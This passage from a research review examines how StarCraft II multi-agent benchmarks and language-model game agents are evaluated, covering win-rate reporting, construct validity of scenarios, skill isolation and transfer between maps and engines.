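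The 320 new games reduce the margin of error for a single policy to about 5 percentage points at a win rate of 50%. They also correct the bias from picking the policy with the best test result, because a policy that was lucky in its 32 games is unlikely to be as lucky again. However, the final score describes the best policy found during training, so an algorithm that reaches 90% and then gets much worse is still credited with 90%.

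Gorsane and colleagues recommend summarising results across maps with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. It is less noisy than the median, but it drops the worst quarter of scores, so it would not reveal that one run in five had failed completely while the others succeeded. Their protocol therefore also includes performance profiles, which show the share of runs that exceed each possible score and make such failures visible.

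A follow-up audit of 29 papers from April to December 2022, *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), found little improvement. Reporting of spread had not meaningfully changed, and a fifth of the papers did not say how they had combined their results. QMIX's published scores still varied widely, except on easy maps where nearly every recent algorithm wins. Researchers were, however, using fewer easy maps. Most of these papers came out before the protocol was published in September 2022 or shortly after, so the audit provides little evidence about whether the protocol had any effect.

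### What the Two-Bridge agents achieved

Panda and colleagues trained MaskPPO, MAPPO and QMIX on all nine Two-Bridge configurations with three seeds each, for a total of 81 runs of 10 million steps each. They report each configuration separately because an average would mix situations that favour different goals.

When both goals were equally far away, win rates mostly stayed below 60% and fluctuated without steadily improving. Placing the enemy nearer did not help. The agents improved most clearly when the marker was nearer, though their win rates still fluctuated during training. In that setup, MAPPO did best and QMIX was generally behind both PPO methods.

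Panda and colleagues also sorted the final games into four outcomes, which show how the agents won and lost:

| Arrangement | Marker reached | Fight won | Fight lost | Time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives equally far | Sometimes, least often with QMIX | Almost never | Not the main failure | Most common outcome |
| Enemy nearer | Not often | Rarely | More often than fights won | Most common outcome |
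| Marker nearer | Much more often, especially with MAPPO and MaskPPO | Rarely | Not the main failure | Still common |

Combat wins were rare even when five Marines faced three, and none of the algorithms consistently did better against fewer enemies. This may be because most episodes, according to the outcome counts, ended with neither side destroyed, so the agents seldom got far enough for the size of the enemy force to decide the result.

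A win rate alone does not show how an agent wins or loses. Two agents might both win 40% of their games, with one losing the rest in combat and the other running out of time. The first needs to fight better or avoid fights, while the second needs to find a goal and reach it. In Two-Bridge, an agent could also win 40% of its games only by marching to the marker, without winning a single fight.

The four categories are still coarse. An unfinished attempt counts as a timeout whether the Marines never crossed a bridge, wandered between the goals or killed four of five enemies. Recording whether they crossed a bridge, how close they came to each goal and how much damage they dealt would separate these cases without new training.

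Panda and colleagues write in their abstract that agents learn coherent manoeuvring and engagement. The final results partly support the claim about manoeuvring, since agents often reached a nearby marker, but not the claim about engagement, since they rarely won fights and lost more than they won when the enemy was nearer. The sentence dates from the March version, which reported the flawed pilots, and seems to have stayed in when the experiments changed.

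Even the marker results need a baseline. When both goals are across the cliff, a 30% win rate is not evidence that the agent looked for the marker, because an agent that repeated one memorised route would win as often. Samvelyan and colleagues included a scripted player in their SMAC results for this kind of comparison, whereas Panda and colleagues compared only learning algorithms.

### A hard task or weak training?

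Panda and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that Two-Bridge leaves room for better methods. They may be right, but low scores from the first algorithms tried on a new benchmark are weak evidence of how hard it is. In 2019, QMIX won 1% of its games on SMAC's corridor scenario, and within about two years the same algorithm won all of its games there with different settings.

Several of the settings look unfavourable for a long march, because an algorithm that stops exploring before its units have crossed a bridge a few times may never learn what is on the other side. In QMIX, the share of random orders fell to 5% over the first 50,000 steps, which is only about 83 episodes if each one runs to the time limit. Hu and colleagues got their large improvement on 6h_vs_8z by making this period ten times as long. MaskPPO received no bonus for keeping its choices varied, and MAPPO received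 a very small one.

The agents also had less practice than the number of steps suggests. If every Two-Bridge episode runs to its limit of 600 steps, 10 million steps amount to about 17,000 episodes. In 5m_vs_6m, where an episode lasts at most 70 steps, 10 million steps amount to more than 140,000 episodes.

None of the three algorithms used a network with memory. This matters less than it would under fog of war, because the map always shows both goals. But the agent cannot remember which goal it chose, so if it is between the two and both look equally good, it may turn towards one and then back towards the other.

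The test procedure may add to the timeouts. During tests, the agents always give their highest-rated orders. A Marine whose highest-rated order is to walk into the cliff will keep doing so, because its position and almost everything else it observes stay the same. During training, an occasional random step could have moved it along the cliff and towards a bridge. Researchers could easily check this by rerunning the saved policies with some randomness. If many timeouts turned into wins, the test procedure would account for part of the failure.

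A scripted player would show what is achievable. It could walk to the marker by the shortest route over the bridges, or attack three enemies with all five Marines at once. If it won nearly every game within five minutes, the task would be feasible, and the agents' failures would be due to their learning. If the script often ran out of time, the time limit would be too short.

To find out whether agents struggle with reaching the enemy or with fighting, researchers could train new agents that start within sight of three enemies. If these agents won reliably, the difficulty in the full task would lie in reaching the enemy or deciding to attack. If they still lost, the difficulty would lie in learning to fight.

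The most informative longer experiment would train QMIX and MAPPO, with ten seeds each, on one configuration, such as five against three with both goals equally far away. Some runs would use a longer exploration period, some a network with memory, and some both. These runs would take a long time, since even the shorter pilot runs took days. But if one of these changes raised the win rate from 30% to 90%, the current scores would mostly reflect the training settings. If none of them helped, there would be much stronger evidence that Two-Bridge is hard for existing methods.

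## Whether a scenario tests the skill it is named after

A precise win rate may not measure the skill a scenario is meant to test. A team that wins 95% of its games in a kiting scenario may have found an easier way to win than kiting. Psychologists have the same problem with traits they cannot observe directly, such as extraversion. They ask whether a questionnaire has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and applies it to tests of AI.

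A combat scenario has construct validity if its score rises and falls with the named skill and with little else. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several signs of this. Scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same skill (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different skills (discriminant validity). The task should also cover every important part of the skill (content validity). A kiting test with one slow enemy on open ground would have poor content validity, because a player in a real match also has to choose where to run.

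### Five checks

| Check | What researchers do | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Remove what the skill needs | Hide the information or rule out the technique | The score hardly changes |
| Compare with a simple rule | Run a script that lacks the skill | The script scores as well as the agent |
| Ask human judges | Have players try the scenario and rate what it demands | They rate another skill higher |
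| Inspect behaviour | Watch replays and count decisions | Agents win in some other way |
| Compare scenarios for the same skill | Test many agents on both | The rankings disagree |

One way to check whether a scenario tests a skill is to remove the information that skill depends on and see whether agents still succeed. The open-loop test of SMAC did this and showed that several maps do not require agents to react to anything. The check fails if agents can get the information another way, as in the Two-Bridge pilots, where the attack orders revealed the enemy. Inspecting behaviour can reveal other problems, and it showed that some agents spared an enemy healer to earn more reward.

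Researchers have checked memory more systematically than any other skill. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) compares agents whose networks have a memory with agents whose networks don't, across 37 cooperative scenarios, including some from SMAX, a fast rebuild of SMAC. Memory gave a statistically significant advantage in only 16 of the scenarios, so a high score in the other 21 is not evidence that an agent remembers anything.

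This comparison can also mislead, because networks with memory are harder to train. On one kitchen layout in Overcooked, a cooking game where the players can see everything, agents with memory scored about 36 points lower than agents without it. So if agents with memory do no better on a task, the task may not need memory, or the agents may never have learned to use it.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) proposes a way to tell these apart. Researchers train the same learner twice, once with only the current observation and once with a complete record of the past or the full state of the game. If the extra information raises the score, a good memory could raise it too; otherwise, memory cannot help on that task.

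A game's name and rules are a poor guide to which skills it tests. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that agents need to observe the card game Hanabi but can solve it without any record of earlier turns. The rules seem to require memory because players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints.

### Testing one ability at a time

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents bsuite, a collection of small experiments meant to have as few confounds as possible. They work like the unit tests programmers write for single parts of a program. Each experiment should target one key issue, leave out distractions, push agents beyond what they can easily do, come in many sizes, and run in under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

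The memory experiment tests recall without requiring aim, route-finding or teamwork. At the first step, the agent sees either +1 or −1. From then on, it sees only zeros and a clock. At the last step, it must report the number it saw at the start, and a guess is right half the time. The length varies from 1 to 100 steps.

Two algorithms without memory failed at every length above one step. A2C with a memory network did well up to 30 steps, then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. Osband and colleagues could explain why it dropped there, because their training method traced errors back through only 30 steps. The score changed where the theory predicted, which is much better evidence that the test measures memory than a single high score would be.

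Another experiment, deep sea, tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and columns and moves down one row per step, going left or right. An agent that goes right every time earns a reward of 1, but each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, which pushes the agent away from that reward. An agent that moves at random goes right every time with probability $2^{-N}$, about one in a million for $N = 20$. Of three algorithms, only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for efficient exploration, worked on large grids.

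Even bsuite has tasks that test more than one skill. It lists catching a falling block under both basic learning and credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a reward), and balancing a pole under those two plus generalization.

StarCraft researchers could borrow the idea of varying the size of the problem. In a kiting scenario, they could raise the Zealots' speed step by step until the Stalkers can no longer escape them. A team that wins by kiting should start losing near that speed. If its win rate barely changes, the team must be winning in some other way.

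### Five mini-games and the demands they share

Kim and colleagues designed each of RTSGameBench's five mini-games around one demand, and then asked people whether the design had worked. Five experienced strategy players who had not helped to build the benchmark played each game once at the easiest level. The games had neutral labels, and the players did not know that each had a target. They rated how much winning depended on each of five demands, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (central). These are the average ratings, with the intended demand in bold:

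| Mini-game | Managing resources | Space and timing | Reading the opponent | Collaboration | Planning against future attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-Constrained Production | **4.8** | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Multi-Front Defense | 1.2 | **4.6** | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Fortified Base Assault | 3.2 | 3.0 | **4.2** | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Allied Team Skirmish | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | **4.6** | 2.6 |
| Anticipatory Wave Defense | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | **4.4** |

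Every rater gave the intended demand the highest score in every game, alone or in a tie. But the other demands averaged 2.2, and Fortified Base Assault scored at least 3 on three of these. Kim and colleagues therefore call the games "targeted probes".

The ratings show what people think it takes to win at the easiest level. A model may win differently, and the demands may change with the level. Time-Constrained Production, for example, requires only income at the easiest level but an advanced unit at the hardest.

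Kim and colleagues had eight vision-language models each play 30 games per level, and had people play ten games per level through the same interface. The table shows win rates for four of the models at the middle level.

| Mini-game | Gemini-3.7-Flash | Grok-4.6 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Muse-Spark-1.2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-Constrained Production | 67% | 83% | 77% | 13% | 100% |
| Multi-Front Defense | 60% | 13% | 47% | 60% | 100% |
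| Fortified Base Assault | 47% | 57% | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Allied Team Skirmish | 40% | 23% | 30% | 17% | 80% |
| Anticipatory Wave Defense | 43% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 80% |

At the hardest level, humans won 60–70% of their games and no model won more than 40% in any mini-game. Several of the models are light, fast versions, so larger ones may do better.

Many differences in the table are within the margin of error, but Grok and Muse differ clearly. Grok won far more often than Muse on production and far less often on defence. This reversal is good evidence that the two games measure at least partly different things, because if both measured the same general ability, the better model should have led in both.

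Kim and colleagues suggest that Grok and GLM are good at economics and scouting but weak at handling forces as a fight develops, because they kept up with Gemini on Time-Constrained Production and Fortified Base Assault but fell behind on the other three games. But the two groups of games also differ in format. Those two last up to ten minutes, have fog of war, and schedule a decision every minute, while the other three last 30 seconds, have no fog, and schedule a decision every three seconds. The models may differ in how they handle the format rather than in those skills.

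The scores also depend on the software that turns a model's answers into orders. At the easiest level of Multi-Front Defense, Gemini won 13% of its games with one such program, 67% with another and 93% with Kim and colleagues' own. The model was the same each time, so none of these figures measures its spatial reasoning alone.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether results in Allied Team Skirmish match those in full two-against-two games, which require teamwork too. Gemini was best or tied for best in both at every level. This is weak evidence that the skirmish tests teamwork, since Gemini also led or tied in every other kind of full game. The rest of the ranking matches less well. At the easiest level, Grok and Gemini each won 83% of their full team games, but Grok won 47% of its skirmishes while Gemini won 100%.

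Researchers could easily add removal checks, which take away information that the named skill depends on. If a model won Anticipatory Wave Defense just as often without the advance list of attackers, it was not using the list to plan. In Allied Team Skirmish, researchers could hide the ally's position, and a model that coordinates with its ally should then do worse.

### Winning without the stratagem

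Hong and colleagues designed HLSMAC, the suite based on classical Chinese stratagems, expecting most methods to struggle unless they followed the intended plan. They trained 21 learning algorithms on its 12 scenarios, and almost 80% of the algorithm-scenario pairs produced no wins. These results show that the scenarios are hard, but the difficulty may come from something other than the stratagems.

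In one counterexample, 16 Zerglings face four Hellbats, Terran vehicles that burn enemies at close range. An algorithm called RIIT reached a win rate of 93% and averaged 88% over three seeds. When Hong and colleagues watched the replays, they found that it had not attempted the deception the stratagem calls for, so its high win rate was not evidence that it had learned the stratagem.

Hong and colleagues therefore propose measuring more than the win rate. They record how often units get close to a key target, how directly they move towards it, how much damage they do to it, how many survive, and how often they use special abilities.

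Counting ability uses is especially informative in the scenario "Shut the Door to Catch the Thief". Five Marines face eight Zerglings and can lower and raise three supply depots like gates. A human expert lowers them once to lure the Zerglings in and raises them once to trap them, for two uses per game. The learning algorithms used the ability 0 to 600 times and the language models 18 to 78 times. GPT-5 often raised the depots right after lowering them, before the Zerglings were inside.

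In 40% of the cases where Hong and colleagues could make the comparison, the new measures explained at least 60% of the variation in win rates. They count this in the measures' favour, but some of the high figures rest on only three data points. A measure that closely follows the win rate also cannot show when a team wins by the wrong method. The count of abilities is useful because it need not follow the win rate.

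The language models had the advantage of instructions, which came at three levels of detail. The first level named and explained the stratagem, the second added the game mechanics, and the third added the expected solution. Four models played each scenario three times at each level. They won three of the 432 games, including one of the 144 in which the prompt contained the solution.

Not knowing the plan can't explain those 143 failures. The models may have misunderstood it or carried it out badly, or the software may have lost information when translating the battle into text and the models' answers into orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, carried out "Clamour in the East, Attack in the West" as two simultaneous attacks, although the distraction has to come first. Hong and colleagues say it is still hard to tell failures of intent from failures of execution. A low score in HLSMAC is therefore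 weak evidence that a model cannot think strategically.

### Trained agents and language models in the same fights

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AVA*, built the AVACraft benchmark to compare vision-language models that have never practised a scenario with agents that train on it. Of its 21 StarCraft II scenarios, 12 test micromanagement, five test coordination and four involve terrain or resources. Agents can receive screenshots, written descriptions, lists of numbers or a mixture.

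On 3m, where three Marines fight three other Marines, the untrained models won far more often than the trained agents. GPT-4o won 81% of its games. The best trained agents, which used QMIX, won 27% after 5 million steps. MAPPO and IPPO won less than 20%, and two other algorithms never won.

The comparison is weak evidence of which kind of agent is better at combat. The trained agents had to learn to read screenshots from scratch, with only a sparse reward. The language models could already read images, and they also received each unit's exact health and weapon delay as text. Agents that receive SMAC's lists of numbers can win nearly every game on 3m, so the trained agents' low scores in AVACraft mostly reflect the difficulty of learning to read screenshots and fight at the same time.

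Adding the text did not help the trained agents. IPPO won 18% of games with screenshots alone and 17% with screenshots and text. But these agents had no earlier training in connecting words to pictures, so giving them the text doesn't make the comparison fair to them.

The language models also did much worse outside the easier scenarios. GPT-4o averaged 31% across the 12 scenarios that the researchers tested. No model won a game with two Colossi against 64 Zerglings or with six Reapers (fast Terran raiders) against eight Zealots. Ma and colleagues interpret these zeros as the true limit of current models.

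A newer system has won one of its three games on the Colossus map. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines GPT-6 Astra, which writes a plan for each map, with JEV, a fast model that picks each unit's orders from a list in about half a second. The pair played 35 SMAC-HARD maps three times each and won only 7 of the 105 games, while JEV without the planner won 3. Planning helped more with damage than with winning, since the average share of enemy units destroyed rose from 17% to 38%. The two versions also differed in other parts of the software, so the planner may not account for all of the improvement.

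In the logs from these games, units with a loaded weapon and an enemy in range attacked in 2,629 of 2,662 decisions, so the system had no trouble with basic fighting. But it rarely kited, which means stepping away from close-range enemies while a weapon reloads. Ma, Zhao and colleagues counted 930 decisions in which a unit could have done this. The unit stepped away in 63 of them and kept attacking in 794. The game paused for each decision, so the models did not have to respond in real time.

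Healers often chose the same patient. The game rejected 500 healing orders because another healer was already treating the target. After a rejection, healers made 378 decisions in which they could have picked someone else, and they repeated the rejected choice in 243 of them. A plan shared by all the units did not prevent this because each unit still chose its own order.

These counts measure kiting and healing more directly than a win rate could, and they do not require a special map for each skill. Ma, Zhao and colleagues say that the counts do not show which action is best, and stepping back is sometimes the wrong choice, for instance when an enemy is about to die. But a unit that steps back in only 7% of the counted situations is clearly not kiting as a habit.

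AVACraft also uses a small panel of human judges, ranging from a professional player to a spectator. Each judge watched ten replays without knowing which kind of agent was playing, and rated whether the agent exploited bugs, made coherent decisions and played like a human. On a scale of 1 to 5, the language models averaged 4.4 and the trained agents 1.9.

The judges complained that the trained agents exploited the game's mechanics, a fault that win rates do not reveal. But a team that usually wins may look more coherent than one that usually loses. Showing the judges equal numbers of wins and losses from each kind of agent would separate their assessment of its style from its success. An effective tactic may also look strange, so playing like a human is different from playing well.

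### Can the skills be separated?

Researchers disagree about how far tests should isolate individual abilities. Osband and colleagues favor isolation, and test memory, exploration and other abilities separately so that developers can see which one is failing. The memory experiment is the best support for this approach, because it showed which ability failed and at how many steps.

Results from strategy games give the same side some support. Grok and Muse ranked in opposite orders on production and defence. GPT-6 Astra and JEV, playing as a pair, won four full games against StarCraft II's built-in AI, two of them at the highest level that doesn't cheat, but lost almost every small battle. A system can evidently be good at economic planning and poor at micro, so the two skills are at least partly separate. But the full games and the battles used different interfaces and opponents, which may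 explain some of the contrast.

On the other side, Kim and colleagues say that decisions in a strategy game affect one another, and they deliberately keep some of that interdependence in their mini-games. Ma, Fu and colleagues go further and argue that simplifying a fight changes the skill. They write that a Marine without Stimpack is essentially a different unit. In normal play, Marines can use Stimpack, which reduces their health but temporarily makes them move and shoot faster. A player has to decide when the speed is worth the lost health, which affects when to chase, retreat and heal.

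This is a reasonable argument about the game, but their experiments hardly test it. They report results on 12 scenarios and list 11 of them as maps without ability use. They also did not compare the same agents with and without Stimpack.

Their experiment on the parts of their own agent is better evidence. The agent can assign roles to units, pick priority targets and look up facts about unit types. Ma, Fu and colleagues switched these parts on and off in a fight between mixed armies:

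| Parts switched on | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Roles | 24% |
| Facts about units | 26% |
| Roles and facts | 65% |
| Priority targets | 50% |
| All three | 87% |

Roles alone added 4 percentage points to the win rate, and facts alone added 6. Together they added 45, rather than the roughly 10 expected if they were independent. Even if each multiplied the odds of winning by a fixed amount, the win rate with both would have been only about 31%. The stated error on each win rate is four or five points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

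Assigning roles raised the win rate from 26% to 65% when the facts were available, but a researcher who tested roles without the facts would have concluded that they were almost useless. This result comes from one model, GPT-4-Turbo, in one scenario, and the parts tested are pieces of software, not skills in the usual sense. Still, it shows that testing an ability in isolation can badly underestimate it if it depends on another.

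HLSMAC has the same problem. The models that were given the solution also had to move the units, so their results could not show whether they understood it. Pocius and colleagues avoided this by having the game control the fighting, but their agents then never had to adapt a plan to what their troops could carry out.

Testing a skill in isolation is easiest to justify for general abilities of a learning algorithm, such as memory. Remembering a number for 30 steps is the same skill whatever else the task contains. The skills that players name are harder to isolate because their definitions refer to the rest of the game. Retreating, for example, is a narrower skill in a scenario where units cost nothing and no reinforcements can arrive.

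Researchers can solve part of this problem by changing one demand at a time. They could run the same battle under all four combinations of fog on or off and Stimpack on or off. If fog lowers an agent's score by 10 points when Stimpack is off and by 40 when it is on, a single figure for "handling hidden information" would be misleading, and the researchers should report both drops.

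## Whether skills carry over to other scenarios and to the full game

If a team has really learned to kite, it should still kite when the fight changes a little. Researchers test this with zero-shot transfer, which means using a trained policy in a new setting without further training. The smallest change they have tried is running the same fight in different software.

### The same fight in a rebuilt engine

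SMAC needs a complete copy of StarCraft II, a download of about 3.7 gigabytes, although it uses only a small part of the game. Michalski and colleagues built SMAClite, which replaces the game with open-source code but keeps SMAC's observations, orders and default settings, so a policy trained in SMAClite also runs in SMAC without changes. SMAClite uses about 100 megabytes of memory, compared with 600 for SMAC, but it is faster than SMAC only with an optional C++ add-on. On the corridor scenario, a step takes 0.014 seconds in SMAC, 0.092 in the pure Python version of SMAClite and 0.010 with the add-on.

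StarCraft II's code is not public, so Michalski and colleagues had to guess how units move and fight. In SMAClite, each unit works out which velocities would avoid a collision and picks the one that best moves it toward its destination. Units that stand still do not give way, so Zealots can still block a passage. But SMAClite has no path-finding, so a unit that meets a wall will often stop.

SMAClite also has no attack animations, so attacks land instantly. In StarCraft II, a Spine Crawler takes about a quarter of a second to strike, which gives a Stalker time to step out of reach. Michalski and colleagues believe instant attacks make kiting much harder. This may be why QMIX averaged only about 15 on 2s_vs_1sc, where many algorithms quickly reach the maximum of 20 in SMAC.

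Researchers tested transfer by running one trained team per scenario in SMAC. For comparison, they also ran a version of each team saved at the very beginning of training. The table shows average returns.

| Scenario | Algorithm | Trained team in SMAClite | Trained team in SMAC | Barely trained team in SMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | QMIX | 16.2 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 3s5z | VDN | 20.0 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
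| MMM2 | MAPPO | 24.6 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| corridor | MAA2C (a relative of A2C) | 20.3 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | IQL (independent learners) | 18.1 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| bane_vs_bane | IA2C (another relative of A2C) | 19.1 | 19.8 | 19.0 |

Michalski and colleagues point out that training in SMAClite raised agents' returns in SMAC in every scenario. They conclude that the two environments require similar skills and that training in one can usefully prepare agents for the other.

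The same numbers also suggest that skills carried over only partly. If they had carried over completely, each trained team would have scored about as well in SMAC as in SMAClite. On 2s_vs_1sc, the trained team's SMAC score was 70% of the way from the barely trained team's score to its own SMAClite score. The figure was 35% on 3s5z, 21% on MMM2 and 7% on corridor. The result on bane_vs_bane is uninformative because the barely trained team already scored 19.

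Doing better than a barely trained team is also a low standard. On 3s5z, a team that killed four of the eight enemies and then lost would earn almost 9 points, about what the transferred team averaged. Michalski and colleagues report returns but not win rates for this test, so the transferred team may have lost every fight.

On corridor, Michalski and colleagues noticed that the real game's Zerglings were much better at surrounding the line of Zealots. The agents had apparently learned a formation that works against clumsier enemies. On MMM2, part of the drop may come from the agents' habit of sparing the enemy Medivac, which earned extra reward in SMAClite but would reduce their reward under SMAC's scoring as the paper describes it.

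### Thousands of fights on one graphics card

*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) introduces SMAX, a version of SMAC rebuilt to run on a graphics card. With agents that act at random, SMAC runs 83 steps per second of the 2s3z scenario, while SMAX runs 540 with one copy of the fight and 2.7 million with 10,000 copies. A single training run is at most 31 times faster, because the computer also has to update the networks. Still, a PPO run takes about ten minutes, so researchers can run many more than the usual five seeds.

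SMAX differs from SMAC more than SMAClite does. SMAX leaves out Medivacs, Colossi and Banelings. Half of its maximum return always comes from reducing enemy health and half from winning, while in SMAC the shares depend on the scenario. Its Protoss units have extra health instead of shields. Rutherford and colleagues argue that this matters little because shields recharge only after ten seconds out of combat, which is unlikely in a short fight. But removing shields changes at least SMAC's 3s_vs_5z, where agents exploited shield recovery.

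The enemies also differ, marching to a fixed point in SMAC but searching for the agents in SMAX, where they use only what each unit can see. Rutherford and colleagues say that agents could always win half their fights by copying the SMAX enemies' script, so any lower win rate is a failure to learn. This is true when the armies are equal, but five Marines copying the script against six would almost always lose.

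Even conclusions about which algorithm performs better can change with the engine. In SMAX, MAPPO did significantly better than IPPO, which Rutherford and colleagues attribute to the global information MAPPO receives during training. But Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two on SMAC's 5m_vs_6m scenario.

Rutherford and colleagues describe SMAX and SMAC as different environments. They moved trained agents between the old and new versions of Overcooked and got similar scores, but for SMAX they only compared learning curves. SMAX uses SMAC's map names, and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) includes tests on the SMAX versions of 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Win rates from those tests are not directly comparable with SMAC results on the maps of the same name.

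### Why most networks fit only one army size

A standard SMAC network cannot run on a map with a different number of enemies. On 2s3z, each unit has six orders that do not involve an enemy and one attack order for each of the five enemies, so the network has 11 outputs. On 3s5z, which has eight enemies, it would need 14. The trained network has no weights for the three extra orders, and it also takes too few inputs. A designer could include spare inputs and outputs for extra enemies, but their weights would be untrained.

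*StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (2018) describes a battle in a way that does not depend on the number of units. Shao, Zhu and Zhao divided the area around each unit into eight sectors and gave the network summary figures for the friends and enemies in each. The network therefore has 93 inputs and nine outputs in a battle of any size. The outputs are eight directions of movement and one order to attack the weakest enemy in range.

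A more flexible solution treats the other units as a set. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling*, use a mechanism called attention. For each other unit $j$, the network computes a short list of numbers $v_j$ that describes it and another list $k_j$ for judging its relevance. It compares $k_j$ with a list $q$ that it computes from the acting unit's own situation, and then takes a weighted average:

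$$w_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad h = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists $q$ and $k_j$. The weights add up to 1, and the summary $h$ has the same length for five units as for fifty. The network estimates the value of attacking an enemy by combining $h$ with that enemy's features. It uses the same parameters for every enemy, so it can value eight attack orders as easily as five. Because an average does not grow with the number of units, the network may not distinguish a small army from a large one well.

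### Moving to larger and smaller armies

Shao, Zhu and Zhao trained agents in the first StarCraft to fight Zerglings with Marines, using a curriculum of gradually harder fights. Agents that had trained up to ten Marines against 13 Zerglings won 97% of those fights. They also won 81% against 15 Zerglings, a number they had never faced. Another team of agents trained up to 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings and won 92% of those fights. It still won 80.5% with 40 Marines against 60 Zerglings.

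These agents learned something that works at other army sizes, but it was mainly when to shoot and where to move, because the attack order set their targets automatically. A script that always attacked the closest enemy also won 87% of the fights with 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings. The researchers give no score for it with 40 against 60, where it might have done as well as the trained agents.

Qin and colleagues trained agents on three or four SMAC maps at once and tested them on related maps. Their method, MATTAR, gives each training map a code, a short list of numbers. One network uses the code to predict what will happen next in the fight, and the policy network also receives it as an input. For a new map, the researchers keep both networks fixed and use 50,000 steps of play to find the mixture of known codes that gives the best predictions. The test is not strictly zero-shot because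 it uses this play on the new map.

The Marine maps show how far these skills carried over. The third column lists how many times as effective as an enemy each of the agents' Marines must be to break even, according to the square law.

| Marines against Marines | In training? | Effectiveness needed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 11 | Yes | 1.21 | 81% |
| 9 against 10 | No | 1.23 | 84% |
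| 8 against 9 | Yes | 1.27 | 96% |
| 7 against 8 | No | 1.31 | 83% |
| 6 against 7 | No | 1.36 | 76% |
| 5 against 6 | Yes | 1.44 | 69% |
| 10 against 12 | No | 1.44 | Under 10% |
| 4 against 5 | No | 1.56 | 2% |

The agents did about as well on new maps as on familiar ones when the new map was no harder than those they had trained on. With four Marines against five, they needed a larger advantage in skill than any training map required, and they almost always lost. Ten against twelve requires the same advantage as five against six, but the agents failed there too, so difficulty depends on more than the ratio of the armies. Part of the difficulty may be that larger teams have to divide their fire.

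Results with Stalkers and Zealots were similar. After training on 2s3z, 3s5z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the agents won 99% of games on 3s4z and 73% on 4s7z, both even maps. When the enemy had one more Zealot, they won 14% on 4s7z_vs_4s8z and 2% on 2s3z_vs_2s4z.

Skills can carry over to a new map even when the win rate there is low at first. MATTAR's earlier training was not enough to win at ten against twelve, but it had evidently taught the agents something useful. With 2 million steps of further training on that map, they reached a win rate of about 86%, while agents that started from scratch reached about 40%.

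### A random ranking for the units

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) report a stricter test in SMAClite in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*. They trained agents on 2s3z and tested them on 3s5z with no practice there. Units that share a network behave identically in the same situation, even when they should do different things. Their method, Diamond Attention, addresses this by having each unit draw a random number at every step and broadcast it to the team. Each unit then ignores teammates with lower numbers, so the unit with the highest number acts without considering its teammates, and the others can adjust to those with higher numbers.

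| Version | Win rate on 2s3z (training) | Win rate on 3s5z (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|
| With random ranking | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| Without ranking | 100% | 0% |
| With dropout instead of ranking | 100% | 0% |

Dropout adds randomness by switching off parts of the network, but it does not rank the units, so Patil and colleagues conclude that the ranking itself made transfer possible. The comparison supports this for their own network. But transfer does not always require a ranking, because Qin and colleagues' agents transferred between similar armies without one. UPDeT, another method without a ranking, won 98% of games on 3s4z after training on a single map, although Qin and colleagues picked the best of three training maps after seeing the results.

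A win rate of 49.7% in an even fight also means the agents were only about as good as the enemy's script. The two versions that scored 0% did much worse than a copy of that script probably would. They may have failed because their policies did not work on the new map, rather than because the units lacked a way to divide up the work. Win rates on several larger maps, with a simple script for comparison, would help separate these explanations.

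The test also changed only the number of units. The agents had already fought with and against Stalkers and Zealots, in the same engine and against an enemy following the same kind of order. The result is not evidence that they could command Marines or fight an opponent that retreats.

### When earlier training helps and when it hurts

Many researchers do not expect zero-shot transfer to work between SMAC maps that differ more than this. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, call it unlikely to succeed. They train their agents on a series of 16 other tasks, then give them 10 million steps of further training on each test map. In their method, a vision-language model recommends the next task based on a recording of the agents' latest fight. The researchers compare this with choosing tasks at random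 and with two versions of a method that chooses tasks by a numerical estimate of how much the agents could learn.

| Earlier training | 10m_vs_11m | 3s_vs_4z | 3s5z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Tasks chosen by numerical estimate (two versions) | 0% and 4% | 0% | 0% and 3% |
| Tasks chosen from video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

Tasks chosen from video helped a great deal on two maps. Tasks chosen by numerical estimate seem to have done harm, because agents trained on them did worse on every map than agents with no earlier training. The uncertainty is large, with a margin of 36 percentage points on the 40% figure, but the pattern suggests that agents can learn habits in one scenario that hurt their performance in another.

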